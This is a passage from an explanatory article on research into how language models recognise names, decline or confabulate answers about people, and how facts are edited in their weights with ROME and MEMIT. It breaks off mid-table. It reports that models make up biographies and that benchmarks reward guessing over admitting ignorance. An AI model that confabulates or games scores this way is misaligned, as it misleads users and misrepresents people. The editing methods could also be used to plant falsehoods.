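The known-entity feature is the less powerful of the two, though. Across the 100 questions, strengthening it reduced refusals only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B not at all. The changes were also very large, about twice the size of the entire hidden state. For example, when the prompt asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B normally output Berlin. At a strength of 200, the output was a statement that it had no access to such information. By 700 it was a request for the correct spelling of his name, and by 1,200 it had begun to break down.

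The features also affect the retrieval of facts. Two attention heads in the upper layers of Gemma 2 2B carry information from a name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, this information includes words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". Both heads normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to a name, even a known one, while strengthening the known-entity feature increased it.

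The known-entity feature affects attention more consistently across models than the unknown-entity feature does. Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature with ten random ones. In each of three models, the known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than the random feature in at least seven of the ten comparisons. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly in nine comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, but in only one in Gemma 2 9B.

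Asking a model directly whether it knows a name is a poor way to measure familiarity. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" on questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" even for unknown entities, and strengthening the features changed this only a little.

### Refusal as the default

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a circuit with similar parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced which features activate or suppress which others on the way to the first word of an answer. Their main example was a question about which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude apologized and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. Asked the same about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The circuit works roughly like this:

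1. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
2. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further.
3. When the name is "Michael Jordan", features related to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
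4. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model gives the answer that its other features favor.

Without the chat format, nothing holds the guess back. Given the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball.

The researchers tested the circuit by changing its features. When they activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, Claude sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make it decline the Jordan question. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

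The circuit can also misfire. When the researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. It said it couldn't confidently name a paper by the less famous Josh Batson. Several of the features that marked Michael Jordan as known were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper by Karpathy. It seems that his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model didn't have a correct title to give.

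If declining is the default, an invented answer needs no internal signal of its own, because it is what the model produces when nothing stops it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. A search of 32,768 features in one small model found one that produces the opening word of refusals but none that marks wrong answers.

### Familiarity in degrees

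A model may have read a name ten times or ten million times, so dividing names into known and unknown leaves a lot out. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether the signal varies with popularity. The dataset had 1,440 names, split equally among Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Of these, 1,200 were real and fell into ten bands by Polish Wikipedia page views. The other 240 were plausible invented names.

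Brzezinka asked twelve chat models "Who is X? Answer in one sentence" in Polish ("What is X?" for cities). Brzezinka then trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question to distinguish names in the three highest popularity bands from invented names. The probe's scores for all the real entities could then be compared with their popularity, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

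| Model | Adapted to Polish | Correlation with popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | Yes | 0.35 |
| Bielik 11B | Yes | 0.57 |
| PLLuM 12B | Yes | 0.28 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, the base of PLLuM 12B | No | 0.10 |
| Gemma 4 12B | No | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 14B | No | 0.11 |

The correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 for the seven Polish-adapted models and at most 0.11 for the other five. Size mattered much less than training text, since the smallest Bielik model had a much higher correlation than a Qwen model nine times as large. The most informative comparison is between PLLuM 12B and its base, which share a design and a size and differ mainly in PLLuM's further training on Polish text. A second pair, built on Llama 3.1 8B, showed a similar increase, from 0.19 to 0.36.

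Even the models with almost no gradation distinguished real names from invented ones. A probe scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on the largest model of each family, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a classifier that used only the letters in the name scored 0.79, so part of the apparent familiarity may be a response to how natural a name looks.

Gemma 4 12B was the only one of the four largest models that ever declined to answer, so Brzezinka used it for a steering experiment. Brzezinka derived a direction for familiarity by contrasting 42 famous athletes with 84 obscure or invented ones. Steering the model towards "unfamiliar" when it was asked about the famous athletes raised its refusal rate from 0.24 to 1.00. Steering it towards "familiar" for the others lowered the rate from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Random directions of the same size ruined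 the text but never caused a refusal.

The steering affected every token the model generated, and the direction was tested on the same athletes used to derive it. As Brzezinka acknowledges, the experiment therefore doesn't show that the model's own familiarity signal normally controls refusal.

A model can also have a familiarity signal without using it to decide whether to answer. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen models each gave 1,600 answers and never declined. Gemma declined 52 to 64 percent of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3 percent of questions about cities, so it seems to have learned to decline biographical questions in particular.

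Strong familiarity also doesn't mean that the model has its facts right. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on the Bielik models in which probes separated 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones almost perfectly, even in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Under strict grading, however, that model didn't answer correctly in all five attempts for any of the famous athletes, and the 11-billion-parameter model did so for only 19. More lenient grading raised the numbers to 6 and 33. Small models often identified the athlete correctly but added honors that the athlete never won, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

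### Estimating knowledge from the name alone

A probe trained on the model's actual performance can do better than one trained to recognize familiar names. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to predict what share of questions about an entity a model would answer correctly. They put each name in a neutral sentence, such as "This document describes George Washington", and took the hidden states at the last token of the name from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. The prediction is

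predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z)

where z is the average of the three states after rescaling, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For Washington, the target was 0.67, because Pythia 12B answered 67 percent of 12 questions about him correctly.

For entities the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the accuracy of six models at 0.58 to 0.68. Wikipedia page views correlated much more weakly, at 0.32 or less. For two of the models, Gottesman and Geva also trained probes to predict how much of a freely written biography would be true, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77.

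The probe's estimate also responds to learning. After LLaMA2 7B was trained further on Wikipedia paragraphs about a single subject, its accuracy on that subject rose by 0.16 on average, and the probe's estimate rose by 0.18. Its accuracy on other subjects fell, but the estimates for them hardly changed. For those subjects, patching could often still recover the answers from the hidden states, so the probe was measuring what the model had stored, including facts it no longer produced.

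Some of the probe's success probably comes from detecting types of people. In a version that reads the hidden state as scores for words, "Senator" and "Players" raised the estimate for Pythia 12B, apparently because the model tends to answer questions about politicians and athletes well. "Senator" scored highly for Rand Paul, who is a senator, but also for Beau Biden and Chelsea Clinton, who never were, although each had a parent in the Senate. The model answered more than half the questions about all three correctly, compared with 35 percent for the average entity. A probe could predict this accuracy fairly well from the circle a person belongs to, even if nothing in the hidden state distinguished one member from another.

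The probe also gives only one number per name. As Gottesman and Geva point out, it might predict that 55 percent of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true without showing whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

### Why a familiar name is not yet a person

The known-entity feature in Gemma 2 is active for LeBron James, San Francisco and "Yellow Submarine". A researcher couldn't tell from its activation alone whether the text mentions a person, a city or a song, let alone which one. Similarly, the probes that Brzezinka trained in Bielik on one kind of entity, such as writers, scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on average when tested on another kind, such as athletes. A signal that carries over this well can't depend much on who somebody is. By contrast, when Yona and colleagues suppressed their Obama neuron, the model's recall of facts about Trump hardly changed.

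A model with a shared signal for familiar names may also have more specific signals elsewhere. Ferrando and colleagues' scoring could not have picked a feature for a single person, because a feature active only for Michael Jordan would have a separation close to zero. In Claude's circuit, earlier features related to Jordan activate the "known entity" features. Those earlier features might represent the man, his name or basketball in the 1990s. The "known entity" features carry very little of that information, because they also respond to every other familiar name.

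Familiarity and identification can probably each occur without the other. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity feature, although most readers would recognize the basketball player. Yona and colleagues found that the Obama neuron still ranked first for most misspellings of his name. These results come from different models, and the first is a single example, but together they suggest that a model could treat a spelling as new and still have access to facts about the person. The same might happen with an unfamiliar alias, such as "Jack Back" for David Guetta.

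The opposite case is an obscure person with a famous name, like the plumber in Leeds called Michael Jordan. If the familiarity signal depends on the name, it will be just as strong for him as for the basketball player. It would then suppress the refusal that a question about an unknown plumber should trigger, and increase attention to "Jordan", where the model retrieves facts about basketball. A description before the name might weaken the signal, but it is unclear by how much.

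The case of namesakes appears to be untested. Ferrando and colleagues didn't include them. Brzezinka linked every real entity to one Wikidata entry but didn't control for how common the parts of its name were. Li and Shi asked about people with namesakes, but they measured only the models' answers and didn't compare people who share a celebrity's name with equally obscure people who don't. The newly released songs may be the closest thing to a test, because a new song can have the same title as an old one. Shared titles could explain some of the 22 percent of these songs that activated the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B, though nobody checked.

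Researchers could test directly whether a familiar name contributes to false answers about an obscure person. They could find real people who share a celebrity's full name, pair each with someone equally obscure who has an uncommon name, and describe both to the model before naming them. They would then measure the familiarity signal at each name and ask where the person was born. Suppose both people were plumbers, and the model declined to answer about the one with the uncommon name but gave Brooklyn, the basketball player's birthplace, for the one named Michael Jordan. The researchers could then suppress the known-entity feature and ask again. If the model now declined both questions, familiarity with the name would be at least part of the reason for the false answer.

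## How false biographical claims arise

A chatbot might wrongly tell a user that a plumber called Michael Jordan was born in Brooklyn. The model may have retrieved the basketball player's birthplace, guessed a likely American city, or misread a document about several people. These errors produce the same output but have different causes, so a fix for one may not prevent another.

The table sorts false claims about people by the failure that caused them. Interventions inside a model support some of these causes, while others are inferred only from what models write.

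| What failed | Example | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no information about the person and answers from the type | Michael Batkin plays pickleball | Interventions on the decision to answer, outputs for where the guess comes from |
| It has the right person but not the fact | Three wrong birthdays for the computer scientist Adam Kalai | Outputs and a mathematical argument |
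| It has the fact but doesn't retrieve it | The wrong winner of an Oscar | Mostly outputs, plus some patching |
| It merges namesakes | Dick Hanley, born in 1936, died in 1970 | Outputs |
| It gives an attribute in a document to the wrong person | Alice lives in Bangkok, although the text puts her in France | Interventions, in short artificial texts |

### Guessing from the type

Even when a model has learned nothing about a person, the name and the question narrow down the plausible answers. The model can also use how common different employers and birthplaces are. Zucchet and colleagues' small model learned these frequencies before it learned anything about individuals.

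The interventions on familiarity signals show that a misfiring signal can make a model answer instead of declining, but they give much less evidence about where the answer's content comes from. For instance, the sport Claude named for Michael Batkin under intervention seemed random.

A false answer about a person often doesn't show whether the model lacked a representation of that person or only the fact requested. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". Both titles were wrong, as was DeepSeek's, but both would suit a machine-learning theorist. The models may have identified Kalai but lacked the title, or they may have had little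 information about him beyond his field.

### A birthday the model has never read

Kalai and colleagues also asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Its three answers were "03-07" (July 3 if it followed the day-first format in the prompt, otherwise March 7), June 15 and January 1. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

They argue that training a model to predict text will produce errors like this even if the training text contains no errors at all. They start from the idea that a model that generates only true statements must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. So they imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from real text and half are random false ones. The model's answer is "true" if it gives the statement a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

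err ≥ 2 × err<sub>quiz</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's generated statements that are false, err<sub>quiz</sub> is its error rate on the quiz, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small.

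A model that has never read someone's birthday has no way to tell the true date from the 364 false ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new.

Suppose the training text states a birthday 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. This share, 0.2, is the singleton rate. By Turing's estimate, about a fifth of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the model has never read. If it guesses a date for each, the share of false statements is

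0.2 × 364/365 ≈ 0.1995

or about 20 percent. The theorem itself is a little weaker, because it has to allow for bad luck in the sample. With N statements, it guarantees with at least 99 percent probability that

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the example, the guarantee is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. With only a million statements, it would drop to about 0.08 − δ.

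The bound would hold even if the model memorized all 20 million birthdays it read only once, because their number is used only to estimate how many other people are missing from the training data. The experiments with invented biographies suggest that a model will also fail on many facts it has read once, so the real error rate could well be higher than the bound.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* contained an earlier version of the result that did not cover prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast birthdays with country capitals, which models rarely get wrong because every capital appears many times in the training text.

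Birthdays are an ideal case for the theorem because almost nothing else about a person predicts them. A birthplace or an employer is partly predictable from the type of person, so guesses about these will be right more often, and the wrong ones will be more believable.

The bound applies to calibrated models, so it doesn't mean that every language model has to make things up. Post-training can move a model away from calibration by teaching it to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never make a false claim.

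### Facts the model has but doesn't retrieve

Some wrong answers concern facts the model has stored. Two results suggest this. Pythia-12B lost some correct answers when questions used alternative names, and Gemini-3-Pro failed on plain questions but did better when given Wikipedia passages. But both results compare only outputs, and the passages may also have helped Gemini guess.

Gottesman and Geva's patching result is stronger evidence, because patching often recovered answers that LLaMA2 7B had stopped giving after further training. Those facts were still in the model, though the researchers had caused the failures themselves through that training.

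In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei tested three small models on questions that included 153 about obscure facts, which were probably in the training text. When asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars ceremony, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named another actor instead of Rod Steiger. It got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong. However, a model can fail to store a fact from its training text, especially when it is this small, so many of these errors may come from missing facts rather than failed retrieval.

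### Two people in one biography

A biography can be false even if every fact in it is true of someone with the subject's name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, built a dataset called AmbigBio to test for this. They took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, with an average of 4.6 people per name. For each name, they retrieved five short Wikipedia passages, which covered about 2.2 people with that name on average, and asked models to write a biography using only those passages. Page titles like "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)" stayed in the prompt, so the models had a way to tell the people apart.

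Llama-2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the death year is that of a different Dick Hanley, from American football. In another example, a paragraph about the historian and explorer John Hemming gave him the schooling of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third.

FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, does not detect this. It splits a text into single facts and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports, so the paragraph about Hanley scores 100. Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, then finds the real person who best fits each group and checks the whole group against that person's page. If seven facts in a paragraph fit the swimmer and three fit only the other Hanley, the paragraph scores 70 on D-FActScore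 instead of 100.

Human annotators scored 100 paragraphs from each of three models. The last two columns give averages per paragraph.

| | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama-2 nearly always wrote what looked like one person's biography, with facts from an average of 1.7 people, while ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. When a program scored all 500 names, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 did only 0.4 points better than the 13-billion-parameter version. All these models date from 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

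AmbigBio supplied the facts in the prompt, so it shows that models merge people while reading, but not whether their weights contain a merged record like the mixed file on the two Michael Jordans imagined earlier. Chiang and Lee also didn't look inside the models. To test for a merged record, a researcher could ask for the same biographies without any passages, then patch in the hidden state from a description of one namesake and see whether the other's facts disappear.

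### The wrong person in a document

Models can also mix up people with different names. Feng and Steinhardt's swaps show that a wrong binding marker is enough to cause a false claim. Their experiment doesn't show whether wrong markers cause most mix-ups in ordinary documents.

Some mix-ups happen after the model has linked everything correctly. For example, it may bind the nurse's job to Greg but follow a stereotype and answer that Laura is the nurse. A wrong marker would produce the same false answer. In long lists, the imprecise position signal could also cause this error.

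Two Dick Hanleys in one document are probably harder still, because the model has to rely on their order or on descriptions like "swimmer".

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that many models guess when they lack a fact, rather than decline to answer, because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so on average it scores slightly higher than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

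They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level between 0 and 1. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the average score for a random birthday is

1/365 − 3 × 364/365 ≈ −2.99

Real test scores reflect this incentive. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini declines often and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject this method.

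These results show what the tests reward, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from developers trying to do well on them.

### Early commitment, late correction

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal parts of language models that determine whether a model answers a question. They tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

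They measured each model's preference from the token scores just before it began to write:

Δ = z<sub>c</sub> − z<sub>a</sub>

Here z<sub>a</sub> is the highest score of any token that typically begins a response like "Unsure" or "I don't know", and z<sub>c</sub> is the highest score of any other token. If the margin Δ is zero or more, the scores favor answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, and it answered. The sign of the margin matched what the models did 97.6 percent of the time.

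Margins tended to be lower for unanswerable questions in every model and dataset, so the models encode some information about whether they can answer. But 27 percent of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more. That share ranged from 11 percent in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 percent in Gemma 3 4B.

Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the margin is also a sum:

Δ = κ + Σ v<sub>k</sub>

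where v<sub>k</sub> is the contribution of one attention head or MLP block and κ covers the small remainder. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a dial that could turn its output down. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while pushing every dial up and then while pushing every dial down. The components whose dials resisted the push make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit. In the typical model it contained about 5 percent of the components.

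The margin in favor of answering grew over the first 80 percent of the layers, even when the model eventually declined, and in those cases it then fell sharply. When the model wrongly answered, the margin rose for longer, and the late drop was too small to make the model decline.

Interventions support part of this account. Amplifying the components that favor refusing, up to threefold, reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6 to 19.7 percent but raised refusals of answerable questions from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Even amplifying them a thousandfold didn't eliminate answers to unanswerable questions, whereas strongly amplifying the components that favor answering nearly eliminated refusals of answerable ones.

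Removing the components that supposedly favor answering unexpectedly switched 31.7 percent of decisions from declining to answering, and only 3.4 percent the other way. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. That makes sense, because the dials select components for how well they separate the two, not simply for whether they favor answering or declining. But it also means that describing the circuit as a contest between early and late components is only roughly accurate.

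The study isn't specifically about people, and it leaves out wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as when Kalai's birthday is. The same components may be involved when a model invents a date for him, but nobody has shown this.

### The opening words of a refusal

Kazei's study covers science, history, culture and cinema, so it isn't specifically about people either. It looks at the end of the process, where the model picks its first word. Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer 147 of 784 questions, nearly always opening with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei found a direction in the late hidden states that separates these refusals from wrong answers. Kazei then added this direction at the last token of the prompt for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly.

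A push along this direction almost as large as the hidden state made 97 percent of the responses begin with refusal words, but only 30 percent were refusals. In the rest, the model began as if to decline, then answered anyway. Forcing it to start with the same words, without changing the hidden states, had about the same effect. The direction therefore controls how the response opens, and the rest follows from the words already written. Two other directions found by different methods also worked, although they point quite different ways, so there is no unique "refusal direction".

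Pushing the opposite way turned 77 percent of refusals into wrong answers, while 93 percent of correct answers stayed correct. All 147 refusals were about events after the model's training data ended, which the model mostly knew nothing about. The result therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the answer whenever it refuses.

The model therefore never declined any of the 153 obscure questions, though it got most of them wrong. It seems to have declined other questions because they contained a recent date, not because it lacked the fact. A question about where an obscure person was born usually contains no recent date, so this model would probably just answer.

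Kazei searched for a feature that marks confabulation and didn't find one. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected the topic or phrasing of the question. The sparse autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in these hidden states, so it could have missed a signal. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default, which produces a confabulation when the fact is missing. Llama 3.2 3B seems closer to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines by default, since Llama declined 97.5 percent of the questions about recent events that it didn't get right. Kazei suggests that post-training sets the default. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to decline questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar training.

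### How often current models guess

The leading models of late 2026 differ enormously in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly. In October 2026, it was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

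A model with a hallucination rate of 59 percent can answer far fewer than 59 percent of questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, was 54. Together with its hallucination rate, this implies that it answered about 59 percent of questions correctly and about 5 percent incorrectly. A model with the same accuracy but GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate would answer about 24 percent incorrectly.

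Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models now counts both accuracy and the hallucination rate, with twice as much weight on accuracy, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. So at least one prominent ranking gives developers a reason to train models to decline to answer.

The questions cover business, the humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, health, law and software, with no separate score for facts about people. A model's rate for biographical questions could be much higher or lower, because some models handle questions about people differently. Gemma 4 12B, for instance, declined Brzezinka's questions about people far more often than those about cities.

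## Correcting a false claim in the model's weights

Suppose a chatbot tells users that Nora Tilbrook, an accountant in Norwich, was convicted of fraud in 2014. She has no convictions, but another Nora Tilbrook, a former estate agent in Hull, was convicted of fraud that year. (Both women are invented.) The accountant asks the developer to stop the model from repeating the claim. The most direct way to do this would be to change the model's weights.

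### What a correction has to achieve

The obvious check is to ask the original question again. A model could pass it and still repeat the claim in another wording, or under the name Nora Penhale, which the accountant used before she married. A full correction has to pass all of these tests:

| Requirement | Question | Right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The claim goes under every wording | Does the Norwich accountant Nora Tilbrook have a criminal record? | No |
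| It goes under her other names | What crime did the accountant Nora Penhale commit? | None |
| It goes in reverse | Which Norwich accountant has a 2014 fraud conviction? | Anything but her name |
| Implied facts change | How long was the accountant's prison sentence? | She never had one |
| Her other facts stay | Where does the accountant Nora Tilbrook work? | Norwich |
| Her namesake's facts stay | What is the Hull estate agent Nora Tilbrook's conviction for? | Fraud |

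The developer can't always tell which facts the claim implies. If the model also states that the accountant left a firm in 2014, this could be true of her career or could depend on the conviction. They have to find out which before deciding whether the correction should change it.

A false claim that someone was convicted of a crime is also harder to correct than a false birthplace, because there is no true conviction to replace it with. The developer could make the model answer "none". If the developer just makes "fraud" less likely, the model might name a different crime.

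### Writing one fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on their causal tracing results. ROME changes the second matrix of a single MLP block. They treat this matrix as a memory that pairs keys with values, which are different from the keys and values in attention. The key consists of the neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is what the block adds to the hidden state there.

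To edit a fact about Nora Tilbrook, ROME would work like this:

1. Run the model on her name after 50 short random texts and average the neuron activations at the last token. This gives the key, k.
2. Search for a value, v, that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the block's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Nora Tilbrook is a", so that she remains an accountant.
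3. Change the matrix so that k produces v.

The last step uses the formula

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W is the original matrix and Ŵ is the edited one. v − Wk is the difference between the output the researcher wants and the block's current output. C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from activation patterns shared by many other names. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name.

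The formula also shows what the edit does to everyone else. For another name with key q, the block's output moves by a fraction of the gap:

fraction = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

Suppose there are only three neurons, C can be ignored, and Nora Tilbrook's key is (3, 4, 0). A name with the key (3, 0, 4) gets 9/25, or 36 percent, of the change, and a name with the key (0, 0, 5) gets none. But a namesake with the same key gets all of it, so the edit would clear the estate agent too.

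A developer could try to avoid this by computing the key from "the Norwich accountant Nora Tilbrook". That might separate the two women when the description comes first, but it can't help when the description follows the name, as in "Nora Tilbrook, the accountant". The edit could also miss the name Nora Penhale, which it reaches only if the earlier layers have already given that name a similar key.

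Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, each in a separate copy of the model. The false answer became more likely than the true one for nearly every edit, and for 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. To check for side effects, they asked about similar subjects for which the old answer was true. The true answer was more likely for 75.4 percent of these prompts, compared with 78.1 percent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning, which also inserted every fact, reduced this figure to 40.4 percent.

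These similar subjects have different names, so the test doesn't cover namesakes. One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Afterwards the model described him as a physician who worked with Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, while its description of the physicist Robert Millikan didn't change. The edit spread to other statements about Curie, as it should, but the model fabricated the new details.

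ROME also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing the reverse takes a second edit, as we would expect from the reversal curse. After an edit to what the model associates with Nora Tilbrook's name, it could still answer with her name when asked which Norwich accountant committed fraud.

### Writing thousands of facts at once

A developer with many complaints needs to make many corrections. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to a method called MEMIT, which computes one change for a whole batch of facts:

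Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to the matrix. K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts side by side, and R holds the differences between the outputs those keys should produce and the outputs they produce now. C₀ represents the keys already in use. It includes a multiplier, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the method preserves old associations when adding new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT requires only a best fit across all the facts.

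MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with real facts, the model gave the new answer to 96.7 percent of the original prompts and 89.7 percent of rephrased ones. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, those figures were 21.0 and 19.6 percent. With MEMIT, accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. However, those facts were sampled at random, and damage is more likely among closely related subjects.

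A valid batch can't contain two requests that have the same subject and relation but different answers. In Meng and colleagues' example, a batch that changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball can't also change it to soccer. If the requests identify people only by name, "Nora Tilbrook has no conviction" and "Nora Tilbrook has a conviction for fraud" would conflict in this way, even though each is true of a different person with that name.

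### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME and MEMIT edit the layers that mattered most, on average, in causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing also predicts where to edit an individual fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and tried ROME at nine different layers. They measured success as

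(p<sub>after</sub> − p<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>before</sub>)

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

The strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how successful an edit there would be. If editing worked best where the fact is stored, the two should be positively correlated, but the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

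Part of the reason may be that ROME rarely failed. Its average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, so there wasn't much variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with MEMIT, with fine-tuning, and when they scored rephrased prompts. Tracing was also nearly useless for choosing a layer when they tried erasing facts, which should depend more on where the facts are. It did best in an artificial task where the model had to produce the right answer from a name damaged by noise, as in tracing itself. Even then, it explained only about 3 percent more of the variation.

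They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others. The tracing results can still be right, because the layer where a fact enters the hidden states may differ from the layer where a change has the most effect. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the old claim is gone. The model could still retrieve "fraud" for Nora Tilbrook in one layer while another layer outweighs it.

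### Implied facts and unrelated ones

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested what happens to the facts around an edit. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows four of their six tests, with ROME's average scores in GPT-2 XL:

| What they tested | Example | Correct |
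|---|---|---|
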